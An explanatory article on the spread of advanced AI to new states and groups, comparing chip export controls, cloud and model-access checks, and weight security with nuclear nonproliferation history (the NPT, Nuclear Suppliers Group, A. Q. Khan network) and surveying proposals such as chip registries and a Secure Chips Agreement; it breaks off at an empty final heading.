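# The spread of advanced AI to new actors: controls on suppliers and monitoring of buyers

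## What spreads, to whom, and where it can be stopped

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced AI from the few companies and countries that develop it first to other states, firms and armed groups. The term comes from nuclear policy, as do many of the tools governments now apply to AI, such as export licences and checks on how buyers use the goods. General-purpose systems cause the most concern. A model that writes good software and answers expert questions in biology is useful to a bank or a hospital, but it could also help someone break into a power company's network or work on a pathogen. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI processors to China since 2022, and has since turned to controls on rented processors and on the models themselves.

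Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that attempts to steer which systems get built and how they spread hinder useful applications along with harmful ones, and become less workable as the number of developers grows. Whether a restriction is worth these drawbacks depends a good deal on who is trying to acquire the technology and whether anyone along the way can refuse to supply it.

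### What it takes to build and run a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. It consists of weights, which are numbers (billions of them, or more) that the model learns in training. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, code and images through the model, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this for weeks or months. The result is a file containing the finished weights. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means applying those weights to a user's request.

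Training a model is a large expense that comes before there is a product, while running it costs little per request but adds up with use. Anyone who has the weights and enough processors can run the model without the developer's involvement and without having paid for the training. The need for processors has grown. According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2026), developers improved their models over the previous year partly by letting them use more computing power while working on an answer. A thief with the weights of such a model but only a few chips would probably get less out of it than the developer does.

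Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI models. It comes from AI chips, which are data-centre processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's H100. Developers link these chips together by the thousand. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, in its summary of the same international report.

Training an advanced model takes more than chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that large training runs are a hard engineering problem that takes talented researchers. A developer also needs good data, efficient algorithms and money. Algorithms were once shared freely, but OpenAI, which published the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019, published almost nothing of the sort for GPT-4 in 2023, so that know-how now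 leaves the leading companies mainly through employees who change jobs. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in compute in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

Governments focus on chips because they are the only input on this list that physically passes through customs. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) dispute the assumption that more compute makes a model more dangerous. They object to rules based on the number of operations used to train a model, such as the 10^26 reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, because developers have built equally capable replicas of large models with less compute. They also object that almost no model reached the threshold, but that criticism quickly became outdated. The point about replicas has held up better, and specialised systems raise a similar problem. AlphaFold,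 which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train by Pilz and colleagues' count, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A rule on large clusters of chips would not cover a tool like AlphaFold.

### Seven routes to the capability

| Route | Supplier | Who acquires | Where someone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI chips | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | A state or company with its own data centre | The export licence before shipment; a site visit afterwards |
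| Renting compute | Cloud companies and data-centre operators | A developer without enough chips of its own | The opening of the account; the scale and pattern of use |
| Paying for model access | The developer or a reseller | Firms, public agencies, individuals | Sign-up and payment; the requests themselves |
| Downloading open weights | The developer who publishes them | Anyone with processors to run them | The decision to publish, and little after it |
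| Stealing weights | The developer or its data-centre host, unwillingly | Intelligence services, competitors, capable criminals | Computer security and the vetting of staff |
| Distilling a stronger model | That model's developer, often unknowingly | A rival developer | Customer accounts; unusual bulk requests |
| Building independently | Sellers of chips, chipmaking equipment and data; skilled staff | A state or well-funded company | Purchases of those inputs; construction of large data centres |

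Buyers can get compute by purchasing chips or renting them, but they still have to train a model or find one to run. Once a chip has been shipped, it can go on to a forbidden user, place or purpose, which export officials call diversion, and the seller may never learn of it. Under remote access, customers use chips in someone else's data centre over a network. The operator keeps the chips, can see how much each customer uses them, and can end the contract.

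Customers who pay for access to a model don't have to train one. They usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. The developer can refuse requests or add safeguards. But someone who holds the weights can run the model without restrictions, alter it for harmful ends or study it to build a competitor, according to an article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. The article adds that a foreign adversary may not need the weights, since the model's answers may already contain information that export law controls.

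An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published for anyone to download. Outside researchers can then examine the model, which is useful, but the developer can no longer recall the weights or control how they are used. A developer loses control in much the same way if the weights are stolen. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who might try to steal them.

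Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the "teacher" model many questions and trains the "student" model to answer as the teacher did, which costs less than training from scratch. An article in Just Security describes distillation as a well-established and often legitimate technique. It becomes a route of proliferation when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy found that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models.

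Withholding a model's weights still makes it harder to copy, even if attackers can distil it. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude from such attacks that arguments over publishing weights are futile, because an attacker can copy a model through its answers alone. But distillation takes a long run of requests through accounts that somebody sold, as well as chips to train the student model, which may pick up the teacher's behaviour only incompletely. Anyone who downloads open weights gets the original model and need not deal with the developer. The objection does apply to a developer who guards the weights closely but sells access to anyone.

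### Who acquires it, and what a delay is worth

Most controls can at best delay the spread of advanced AI, and Pilz and colleagues explain why. A model's performance depends on how many operations the developer's investment buys and how well algorithms turn those operations into performance. Over time, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. The "access effect" is a fall in the price of any given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The "performance effect" is that the same budget buys a better model each year. A dangerous skill therefore tends to reach the biggest spenders first, then companies with moderate budgets and eventually individuals, by which time the biggest spenders have better models.

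A rival great power, which in this debate nearly always means China, can expect to build powerful models of its own sooner or later. Controls on such a state succeed if the leader stays ahead for as long as the lead matters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and has a commercial stake in the answer, argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months. Even a small lead can matter a lot in zero-sum contests, where the better model takes most of the gain. Pilz and colleagues have financial trading and litigation in mind, but warfare seems to fit at least as well. They also give a reason for doubt, which is that when a task has a performance ceiling, the leader stops improving and the follower catches up.

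Middle powers have money, energy or talent but no developer at the frontier, and they mostly buy from the leaders. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the Gulf states drew particular attention in Washington for their capital and energy. The US AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 made this middle position a legal category. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the rule aimed to keep a second tier of countries at least a generation behind the frontier and to lock out a third tier, including China. For a middle power, such a delay is largely a commercial and diplomatic grievance. Suppliers often worry less about the country itself than about whom its data centres might end up serving.

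Companies want advanced AI mostly for ordinary business, and they contribute to its spread mainly as intermediaries. Based on its research into the spyware trade, the Atlantic Council recommends that regulators regulate each network of subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a whole. It also recommends tracking individuals, because founders and staff of spyware firms tend to move to new companies once the old ones attract scrutiny.

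A criminal or terrorist group needs only a model good enough for one attack, even if others have better ones, so what matters is when it can get such a model. Threats of retaliation restrain states but do little to deter a suicide attacker, and Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, infer that defenders must be able to block each kind of attack. A delay of months can help a good deal if someone uses the time. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that society should make the most of "adaptation buffers", which The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* explains as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. Software makers, for instance, could use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers have models as good. In biology, delay may do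 little more than postpone the harm. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop.

These types overlap, which causes the most trouble when an army buys through civilians. The distillation article in Just Security warns that capabilities taken from American models could flow into Chinese military and intelligence systems through military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology. A seller may see only a software company, or a university laboratory with a plausible research project. The end user, the party that finally uses the item, could be a weapons institute not named on the order.

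Commercial developers outside China also work with armed forces to adapt civilian models, according to Khlaaf and colleagues, who cite a pitch by the American company Scale AI to US Special Operations Command for an "AI ammo-factory". They are particularly concerned that models trained on personal data can be used for surveillance and target selection, whoever the buyer is. Officials therefore learn very little about how a model might be used by asking only whether it is a civilian product.

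### Controlling supply, watching buyers and reducing demand

A supply-side control restricts what a supplier may sell, ship, publish or give access to. The simplest example is a ban on exporting a class of chip to a given country, which in its pure form requires knowing only where the chips are going. Demand-side monitoring means finding out who seeks a capability, who backs them and what they do with it, before and after the sale. Its basic tool is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, long used by banks, in which a seller must establish a customer's identity, ownership and purpose. Demand reduction means making an actor want the capability less, for example by offering security guarantees.

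Demand-side monitoring of AI means watching buyers, whatever their motives. This is narrower than what nuclear scholars usually mean by the "demand side", which is demand reduction. They ask why a state wants the bomb, whether from fear of a neighbour, domestic politics or a desire for prestige, and what would make it want the bomb less. The standard answer to the second question is a credible alliance.

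Reducing demand seems unlikely to work as well for AI, because governments and companies want the technology for ordinary economic reasons, which security guarantees don't remove. Reliable access may be the nearest equivalent to such a guarantee, because a middle power that can count on using a foreign model has less reason to build its own. However, it also comes to depend on the supplier.

Rules often combine supply control with monitoring. A catch-all control requires a licence even for unlisted goods when the exporter knows or suspects a forbidden end use, so its reach depends on what the exporter learns about the buyer. The Atlantic Council proposes a similar approach for AI models, with disclosure of the ultimate owners of every reseller and enterprise customer in the chain. The weakness of all such rules is that they rely on information from the buyer, or from a seller who wants to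 close the deal.

Watching buyers also becomes more expensive as their number grows. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) argues that export controls and cloud rules delay the spread of AI for a limited time, and that the delay is longer if enforcement costs rise slowly with the number of actors to monitor. Sytsma would use that time to guard the inputs needed to turn a capability into a harm. One such input is DNA synthesis, which Barnett and Scher suggest monitoring. Someone who has used a model to design a pathogen may still have to order genetic material from a company, which can ask who the customer is.

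## How nuclear suppliers and buyers were controlled

Governments have tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, and they wrote many of the present rules in response to failures. A bomb needs fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent uranium-235, the useful isotope, and a modern weapon needs around 90 per cent. States usually raise the share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactor fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it out chemically. Both routes need large plants with unusual equipment that few countries could make in the 1970s, so suppliers could hope to prevent a bomb by withholding that equipment. But power stations use similar reactors and buy fuel from similar enrichment plants, so refusing all sales would have ended civil nuclear trade.

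### The treaty and the suppliers' lists

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, is a bargain between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them, and all other parties promise not to make or accept them. In return, those other parties keep access to civil nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspections apply only to the peaceful nuclear activities of states without nuclear weapons, according to the reference entry *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, and the treaty has no procedure for verifying what the five do to prevent proliferation. India, Israel and Pakistan never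 joined.

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars parties from providing fissile material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. These are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify that nobody diverts the material to weapons. The treaty doesn't define "especially designed or prepared". According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), fifteen supplier states met between 1971 and 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They also wanted fair commercial competition, presumably because any of them could have won orders by scrutinizing buyers less than the others did.

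The Zangger Committee produced a "trigger list" of reactors, enrichment equipment and other goods whose export triggers a demand for safeguards. Its members sell these goods to a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on three conditions: the buyer must not use the resulting material for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards, and must not pass the goods to another country outside the treaty unless that country accepts safeguards too. The committee now has 39 members, including China and Russia. Its understandings aren't binding under international law, and each government applies them through its own export legislation. The list also needs regular updates. The NPT Briefing Book records added detail on centrifuges in 1984, a large expansion to cover other enrichment methods in 1994, and the most recent changes in November 2025.

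In May 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The following year, seven governments began meeting in London: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which was also open to suppliers outside the treaty, such as France at the time. The group has 48 member governments, according to its own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026).

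NSG members agreed to authorise a sale of trigger-list goods only after the buyer's government had given formal assurances about their use. For the most sensitive items, such as enrichment technology and heavy water, the buyer must also get the supplier's consent before passing them on. According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, one UK office checks whether the goods are on the list and need a licence, and another decides whether the sale meets the guidelines and asks the buyer's government for assurances if necessary. The NSG has no secretariat and doesn't vote on individual sales, so a buyer always deals with a national licensing authority.

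Until 1992, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could sell a reactor under safeguards that covered only that reactor, even if the buyer ran an uninspected plant elsewhere. That year the group made "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear activities, a condition of new trigger-list sales to states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. In 2008 it made an exception for India, which had kept its weapons programme outside inspection. India separated its civil plants from its military ones, placed the civil ones under safeguards and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. The exception brought more Indian plants under inspection, but it also allowed India, whose nuclear test had prompted the group's creation, trade that the rules denied to other countries outside the treaty.

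It is hard to say how many weapons programmes these conditions prevented. According to the IAEA circular, members have refused listed goods to few of the treaty's parties, and almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. That fits a system aimed at a few suspect buyers. But the record of refusals leaves out orders that buyers never placed because refusal was certain, and orders that went to a less careful supplier. Governments outside the group have complained that they had no part in writing its conditions and that these may keep civil technology from them.

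### Accounting for fissile material

Safeguards are largely a form of accountancy. Operators record all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or remains in each area of a plant. Inspectors compare those records with their own measurements, for which they weigh containers and take samples, and they leave seals and cameras in place between visits. At each stocktaking they calculate how much material is missing from the books:

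material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and ends with 208 kg, its records show 2 kg missing. Imprecise scales and material stuck in pipes could explain the gap without any theft. The IAEA compares such gaps with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Small plants are fairly easy to check against that figure. But if a large reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant therefore have to watch the process itself as well as check the arithmetic.

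The books also cover only what a state has declared. Iraq, a party to the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. The programme came to light after the 1991 Gulf War. In response, the IAEA strengthened its safeguards from 1997, including by giving inspectors wider access in states that accept an additional protocol.

Iraq also exposed a gap in the export rules. According to the NSG's history, which doesn't name the country, a treaty party bought ordinary industrial goods that weren't on the control lists and used them to build equipment that was. The group responded by adding a second list for dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. This list took effect in January 1993 and includes machine tools and lasers. It had about 65 entries, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

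### Checking the buyer

An exporter can assume that a reprocessing plant will be used for reprocessing, but can't tell from a precision machine tool whether it will go to a car factory or a nuclear programme. Licensing officials therefore ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states who will use the goods, where and for what, and promises not to resell them without permission. Before granting a licence, they can check whether the company exists and whether the order suits its business. After delivery, they can visit the site to check that the machine is there. Without these checks a certificate proves little, because a front company can sign one too.

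A rejected buyer can also try another country. NSG members have agreed to notify each other when they refuse a dual-use sale, and not to approve a similar one without first consulting the government that refused. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, calls this the "no undercut" policy. It protects the cautious exporter from losing the sale to a rival, and it shares what one government knows about a buyer with all the others. An amendment from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) also advises restraint in selling sensitive nuclear technology to any state with organisations on its territory that are under active refusals from more than one member.

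Shared licence refusals come only from member governments, concern named buyers, and exist only where someone applied for a licence. They therefore miss buyers who use a new company name or ask for goods that need no licence.

### The A. Q. Khan network

In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and copied its centrifuge designs. After returning to Pakistan, he came to lead the country's enrichment programme and bought much of its equipment in Europe.

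His agents bought parts because the control lists of the time mainly covered finished nuclear equipment. In 1978, for example, Pakistan obtained high-frequency inverters, which regulate the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. Their stated use was in a textile mill. Britain added such inverters to its control list only after a member of parliament asked about the sale.

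Khan also began selling nuclear technology in the late 1980s. Iran received designs and parts for his first centrifuge model, the P-1, and later drawings of the more advanced P-2. North Korea received sample centrifuges. Libya ordered the most, a whole enrichment plant with parts for thousands of centrifuges, and also received drawings of a nuclear weapon.

Khan's network divided the production of centrifuge parts among many companies. President George W. Bush said in February 2004 that Khan's deputy, B. S. A. Tahir, used a computer business in Dubai as a front. Tahir had a factory in Malaysia make parts from Pakistani designs and ship them to Dubai, and he sent parts from European agents through the same port. A supplier might see only an order for metal components from a trading company in a country with no weapons programme. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive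 export control law at the time. The orders were recognisable as a centrifuge plant only when put together, and no licensing office received them all.

American and British intelligence services knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping to Libya, according to the political scientist Alexander Montgomery in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. By 2003 they had penetrated his network deeply enough to follow parts from the factory to the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and have the ship intercepted. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

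Montgomery argues that Khan's network slowed its customers down, although most accounts treat it as a disaster for nonproliferation. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole, and the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also came without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers have but can't write down, such as why the designers had chosen one material over another. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to build this one. Montgomery cites the physicist Scott Kemp's estimate that it took six years to develop, while countries that built simple centrifuges by themselves took two on average. Libya and Iran had the same difficulties and often received used or broken parts. Khan said that both countries lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how.

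Khan's customers were also easier to find because they used the same parts. Once foreign agencies knew what his centrifuges looked like, they could recognise orders for the parts, and discovering the supplier exposed its clients. The same knowledge helped saboteurs attack Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus.

The argument is persuasive for Libya, which bought a great deal but enriched almost no uranium for a weapon. It is less persuasive elsewhere. Montgomery accepts that North Korea chose the better P-2 design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, though its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed little to Khan. Iran spent years on a poor centrifuge, but it learned to build and run centrifuges on a large scale, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. Kemp's comparison is also open to question, because the countries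 that developed simple centrifuges in two years may have had better engineers and industry to begin with. The network's exposure also depended on agencies that had infiltrated it and let it run for years, which could have ended differently.

### Rules and records after Khan

In 2004, the NSG added a catch-all control to its guidelines, covering unlisted goods that are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule could have covered the inverters supposedly bought for a textile mill, but only if someone had suspected that the stated use was false.

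In April 2004, *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) extended such duties to every state, including those, like Malaysia, that belonged to no suppliers' group. Every state must control exports, goods in transit, and the financing and transport that would help proliferation. It must also establish end-user controls and punish violations. The resolution was aimed chiefly at non-state actors, and it bars governments from helping them acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

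How strict these controls are still depends on each government, because *Resolution 1540 (2004)* calls for "appropriate effective" measures and leaves the details to national law. It also set up a committee, initially for two years, to report on progress, and asked every state to describe its measures within six months. The committee receives reports from governments but doesn't inspect customs posts, so a country can have a good law that few officials enforce.

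Researchers outside government have found ways to look for suspicious buyers in public records. Project Alpha at King's College London is one of several groups that study nuclear programmes through sources such as satellite images, scientific papers and social media. C4ADS, a non-profit in Washington, uses bills of lading, the shipping records that name the sender and receiver of a cargo. Firms sell these records in bulk. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes the method and a pilot project that C4ADS ran with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, another American non-profit.

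In its study of Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 organisations that American or Japanese authorities had identified as buyers for the country's nuclear programme. It found all the foreign companies that had sold to them, and then every other Pakistani company that bought from those sellers. It identified 3,080 new entities of concern from records of about 36,000 shipments. C4ADS rated some companies as especially risky. During the research, at least six of these were added to the Entity List, a list of foreign parties to which exports require a licence, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls.

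Six listings suggest that the method can find companies that officials also consider dangerous, but they are little evidence about the other 3,000 or so. A foreign firm that sells bearings to a weapons laboratory probably also sells them to ordinary factories, so sharing a supplier with the laboratory is only a reason to investigate a company further. C4ADS used company registries and other records to investigate, which took a lot of expert time.

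The pilot project used machine learning to reduce the work. One program looked for shipments by known suspects whose names appeared in different spellings. It compared addresses, cargoes and trading partners as well as names, and roughly doubled the number of shipments that analysts could attribute to those suspects. Another program learned to compress and reconstruct ordinary trade records. Its training data excluded known suspects, so it made large errors when reconstructing shipments like theirs, and these errors marked the shipments for review. The researchers drew 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the US government later listed at least four of them.

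One of these leads was a company about half an hour's drive from an enrichment site. It had imported lathes, bearings and heat exchangers but did not appear online or in company registries. It had not traded directly with known suspects, so a search for such trade had missed it. The United States later acted against two of the company's foreign suppliers, but the shipping records were too vague to show whether any of the goods needed a licence. Arterburn and colleagues also found that searching by product category was of little use for finding new suspects, because the categories are far broader than the entries on a control list. They add that governments could restrict access to trade data in future.

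Trade records cover only shipped goods. Trainer and Finlay, writing for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, point out that these records miss the requests that companies turn down themselves. A manufacturer that receives a suspicious enquiry has little reason to apply for a licence, since an application costs money and will probably fail. It drops the order without telling anyone, and the buyer tries another manufacturer. Stimson and a partner organisation, NSquare, held a competition for ways to collect this information without exposing the companies that provided it.

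One competition entry proposed a database that would automatically record incoming orders across an industry, so that a seller could look up how a buyer's earlier requests had fared. A new front company, however, would have no history to look up. Another entry would grade buyers by the share of their attempted dual-use purchases that went through, but a buyer who had deceived every previous seller would get an excellent grade. A further proposal, to compare delivery addresses, could help with both problems, because a network can register a new company fairly quickly but can't easily move the plant it is building. Trainer and Finlay conclude that no single entry would meet the competition's aims, but they see promise in combining them.

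### Why so few states have the bomb

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a tenth, South Africa, built some and dismantled them. Many other states could probably have built them. If the controls explain this restraint, withholding technology works fairly well, but the controls may have had less effect if most states didn't want the bomb.

The political scientist Matthew Kroenig makes the best-known case that outside supply helps nuclear weapons spread in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010). He studied "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design, and found that states receiving it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. France, for example, helped Israel build a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona from the late 1950s. Kroenig argues that governments give such help for strategic reasons, above all to states that threaten the supplier's enemies more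 than the supplier itself. A suppliers' agreement won't stop a government that wants a particular country to have the bomb, because each government applies the trigger list itself.

In *Atomic Assistance* (2012), Matthew Fuhrmann used data on more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements and concluded that countries receiving even ordinary peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly when they faced a security threat. Civil projects train engineers and provide equipment, which makes a bomb easier to attempt. India's use of the Canadian reactor is an example. Fuhrmann's finding counts against the NPT bargain, which offers civil technology as the reward for giving up weapons.

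Both face the objection that states already interested in a bomb are the most likely to ask for help, in which case some of the link between assistance and weapons would reflect motive. Montgomery uses Kroenig's work to count fourteen transfers of sensitive technology between 1958 and 2002, and adds that they had limited success. The states that seek help are often the least able to use it, because they lack industry or manage their programmes badly. Personal dictatorships, for instance, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often.

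Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) sets out three models of the demand for nuclear weapons. In the security model, a state seeks the bomb to deter an enemy that it can't otherwise match, as Pakistan did with India. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for a weapons programme because they gain from it. Sagan explains India's 1974 test largely in this way. In the norms model, a state builds or refuses the bomb as a symbol of what a modern state should do. Sagan attributes France's decision to build the bomb partly to prestige, and Ukraine's decision to give up the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union partly to the standing of the NPT.

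The models imply different policies, which can conflict. If insecurity drives proliferation, the United States should promise to defend its allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. But relying on nuclear weapons to defend allies also suggests that the weapons are useful, which weakens the norm against having them.

Jacques Hymans's *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) provides the strongest evidence that demand limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The number of states able to build a bomb has kept growing, while the number that have one has barely changed. Hymans argues that this is because very few leaders combine fear of an outside enemy with the intense national pride needed to decide to build one. Other scholars, whom Montgomery cites, classify Japan, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia and West Germany as states that explored the idea of a weapon and went no further, apparently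 because they lacked a clear motive. Supply controls can hardly explain their restraint, since all five were advanced industrial countries and Japan bought a reprocessing plant from France.

Libya, by contrast, wanted the equipment and had the money, but it had trouble making its purchases work, and tighter export controls probably added to that trouble. The two accounts therefore differ less over individual countries than over how many belong in each group. Supply controls matter for states that want a bomb but can't yet build one, and there have always been few of these. Many more states are able to build one, and for them what matters is whatever keeps them from wanting to.

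Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) that states with a defence guarantee from a nuclear power were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. A guarantee can also strengthen a supply control, as it did in South Korea. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn some of its troops, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned South Korea that their alliance was at stake. South Korea might have found another supplier for the equipment but not another protector like the United States, and it gave up the plant in 1976.

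## Proposals to apply nuclear nonproliferation to AI

In 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI suggested that very powerful AI would need an international inspectorate like the IAEA. Many researchers have since drawn lessons from nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Researchers concerned with the spread of AI mostly compare chips to enriched uranium, a scarce input that suppliers can withhold. They disagree about whom to restrict. Some would deny chips to terrorists and a few hostile states, and others to any country with lax rules. One group would stop everyone from training models above a fixed size.

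### Denying AI to terrorists and pariah states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats great powers and terrorists separately. It predicts that great powers will restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so it proposes denying them the capability itself by controlling chips, guarding secrets and adding safeguards to the models that companies offer to customers.

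"Compute security" means knowing where every high-end chip is and preventing smuggling. Under one proposal, a seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Companies with a good record could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and officials would confirm the disposal of old ones. Chipmakers could also add controls to the chip's built-in software. A chip could calculate its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals from several known places, and shut down if it was in the wrong country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation code. The proposal predicts that such features would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but it would keep export controls too.

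"Information security" covers model weights and research ideas. Companies would limit which employees can access the weights, and governments would help vet staff and share what they know about hackers. The aim is to stop well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model out of conviction. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep out the most capable states, because that would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry more about publication, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. These proposals leave a gap, because a government that steals a model may guard it less carefully than its developer did.

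"AI security" applies to models that customers use through a company's service, and its safeguards work only while the model's weights stay secret. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would filter questions and answers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks would let a verified virologist use functions that a new anonymous account could not. Government experts would test the safeguards, partly because much knowledge about weapons is classified. The authors advise against licensing developers because good practice changes every year. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if its model helped someone cause serious harm.

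### An agreement among chip suppliers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to advanced AI chips as a reward for good regulation. An International AI Agency would set safety standards and check whether countries follow them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not passed the check. This copies the NPT's rule that suppliers may sell nuclear equipment only under IAEA safeguards.

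Any country could qualify for membership by regulating its frontier developers, tracking its chips and accepting monitoring. The agreement needs only a few members to work, because the main chip suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China. A country outside the agreement would keep the chips it had but lose access to new generations. He considers this a serious penalty, because a stockpile of AI chips becomes outdated within a few years at most.

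Belfield also argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production have only 1 to 3, which leaves fewer companies to persuade and inspect. But the comparison leaves out everyone who handles a chip after it is made, such as server makers and distributors, and a smuggler needs to deceive only one of them.

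A registry would partly fix this. Companies would record every transfer of a chip, from manufacture to destruction, beginning with reports from six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors would also audit a random sample of sellers and data centres. Belfield thinks a sample would probably be enough, because anyone diverting chips to train a frontier model would need a great many of them.

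Belfield accepts that withholding chips encourages other countries to smuggle them, make their own or find ways to train models with fewer. The agreement could also cause the resentment that the NPT does by dividing countries into those that may have a technology and those that may not. He expects complaints from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. China might see the agreement as hostile, though it would at least give China a way to regain access to chips. The plan depends on better models continuing to need more compute, and Belfield says the case for it would be much weaker if they didn't.

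"Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz discusses, adds a promise to share the benefits of AI widely, which brings the proposal closer to the NPT's original bargain.

### Treaties that would limit training and research

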